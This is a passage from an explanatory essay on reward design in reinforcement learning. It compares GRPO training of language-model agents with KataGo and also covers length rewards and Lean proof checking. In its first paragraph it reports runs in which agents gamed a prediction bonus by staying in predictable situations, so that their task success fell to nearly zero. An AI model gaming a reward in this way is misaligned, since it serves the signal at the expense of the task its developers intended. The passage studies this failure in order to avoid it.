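When every attempt in a group failed, their rewards differed only by the bonus and a small penalty for invalid actions. Suppose four failed attempts earn bonuses of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. If the bonuses were ten times smaller, the advantages would be the same. In Wang's runs, the models learned to predict almost perfectly by staying in predictable situations, and their success rate fell to nearly zero.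 Cutting the bonus to a tenth made no difference. Removing the division by the standard deviation brought success back to the level of training without the bonus.

KataGo avoids this failure because its search compares utilities in fixed units. Its score utility still decides between moves when the result looks certain, which is useful in Go because extra points protect a lead against small misjudgments. Accurate predictions, by contrast, don't bring an agent closer to finishing its task if it can make them while doing nothing useful. The lesson therefore needs another condition, that a bonus should reward something worth having even when two attempts earn the same main reward.

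Rewarding a model for shorter answers raises the same issue. According to *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), when developers add a length reward to the main reward, it still influences the model even when the main reward is nearly the same for all its answers. The paper recommends multiplying the two instead, so that length matters little when the answers are bad. The Go equivalent would count points only in games the engine wins. This would discourage slack moves but give a losing engine no reason to keep the score close.

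Partial progress is safer to reward when an exact checker can verify it. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, lets a computer check every step. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) reports that rewarding both complete proofs and individual steps worked better than rewarding either alone. Rewarding only the final result led to gradual improvement that leveled off early.

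Detailed information can also help without being part of the reward, as Wu found with KataGo's ownership and score predictions. Wang similarly turned the prediction bonus into a separate training task, and the mid-sized, 4-billion-parameter model no longer collapsed. But in one set of matched runs, it succeeded 68.6% of the time with the real observations as targets and 78.8% on average with scrambled or random ones. The extra training itself seems to have helped, rather than anything the model learned about its surroundings. The content of KataGo's ownership predictions is more likely to matter, because the final board shows exactly who owns each point. Training a version of KataGo to predict scrambled ownership maps would test this.
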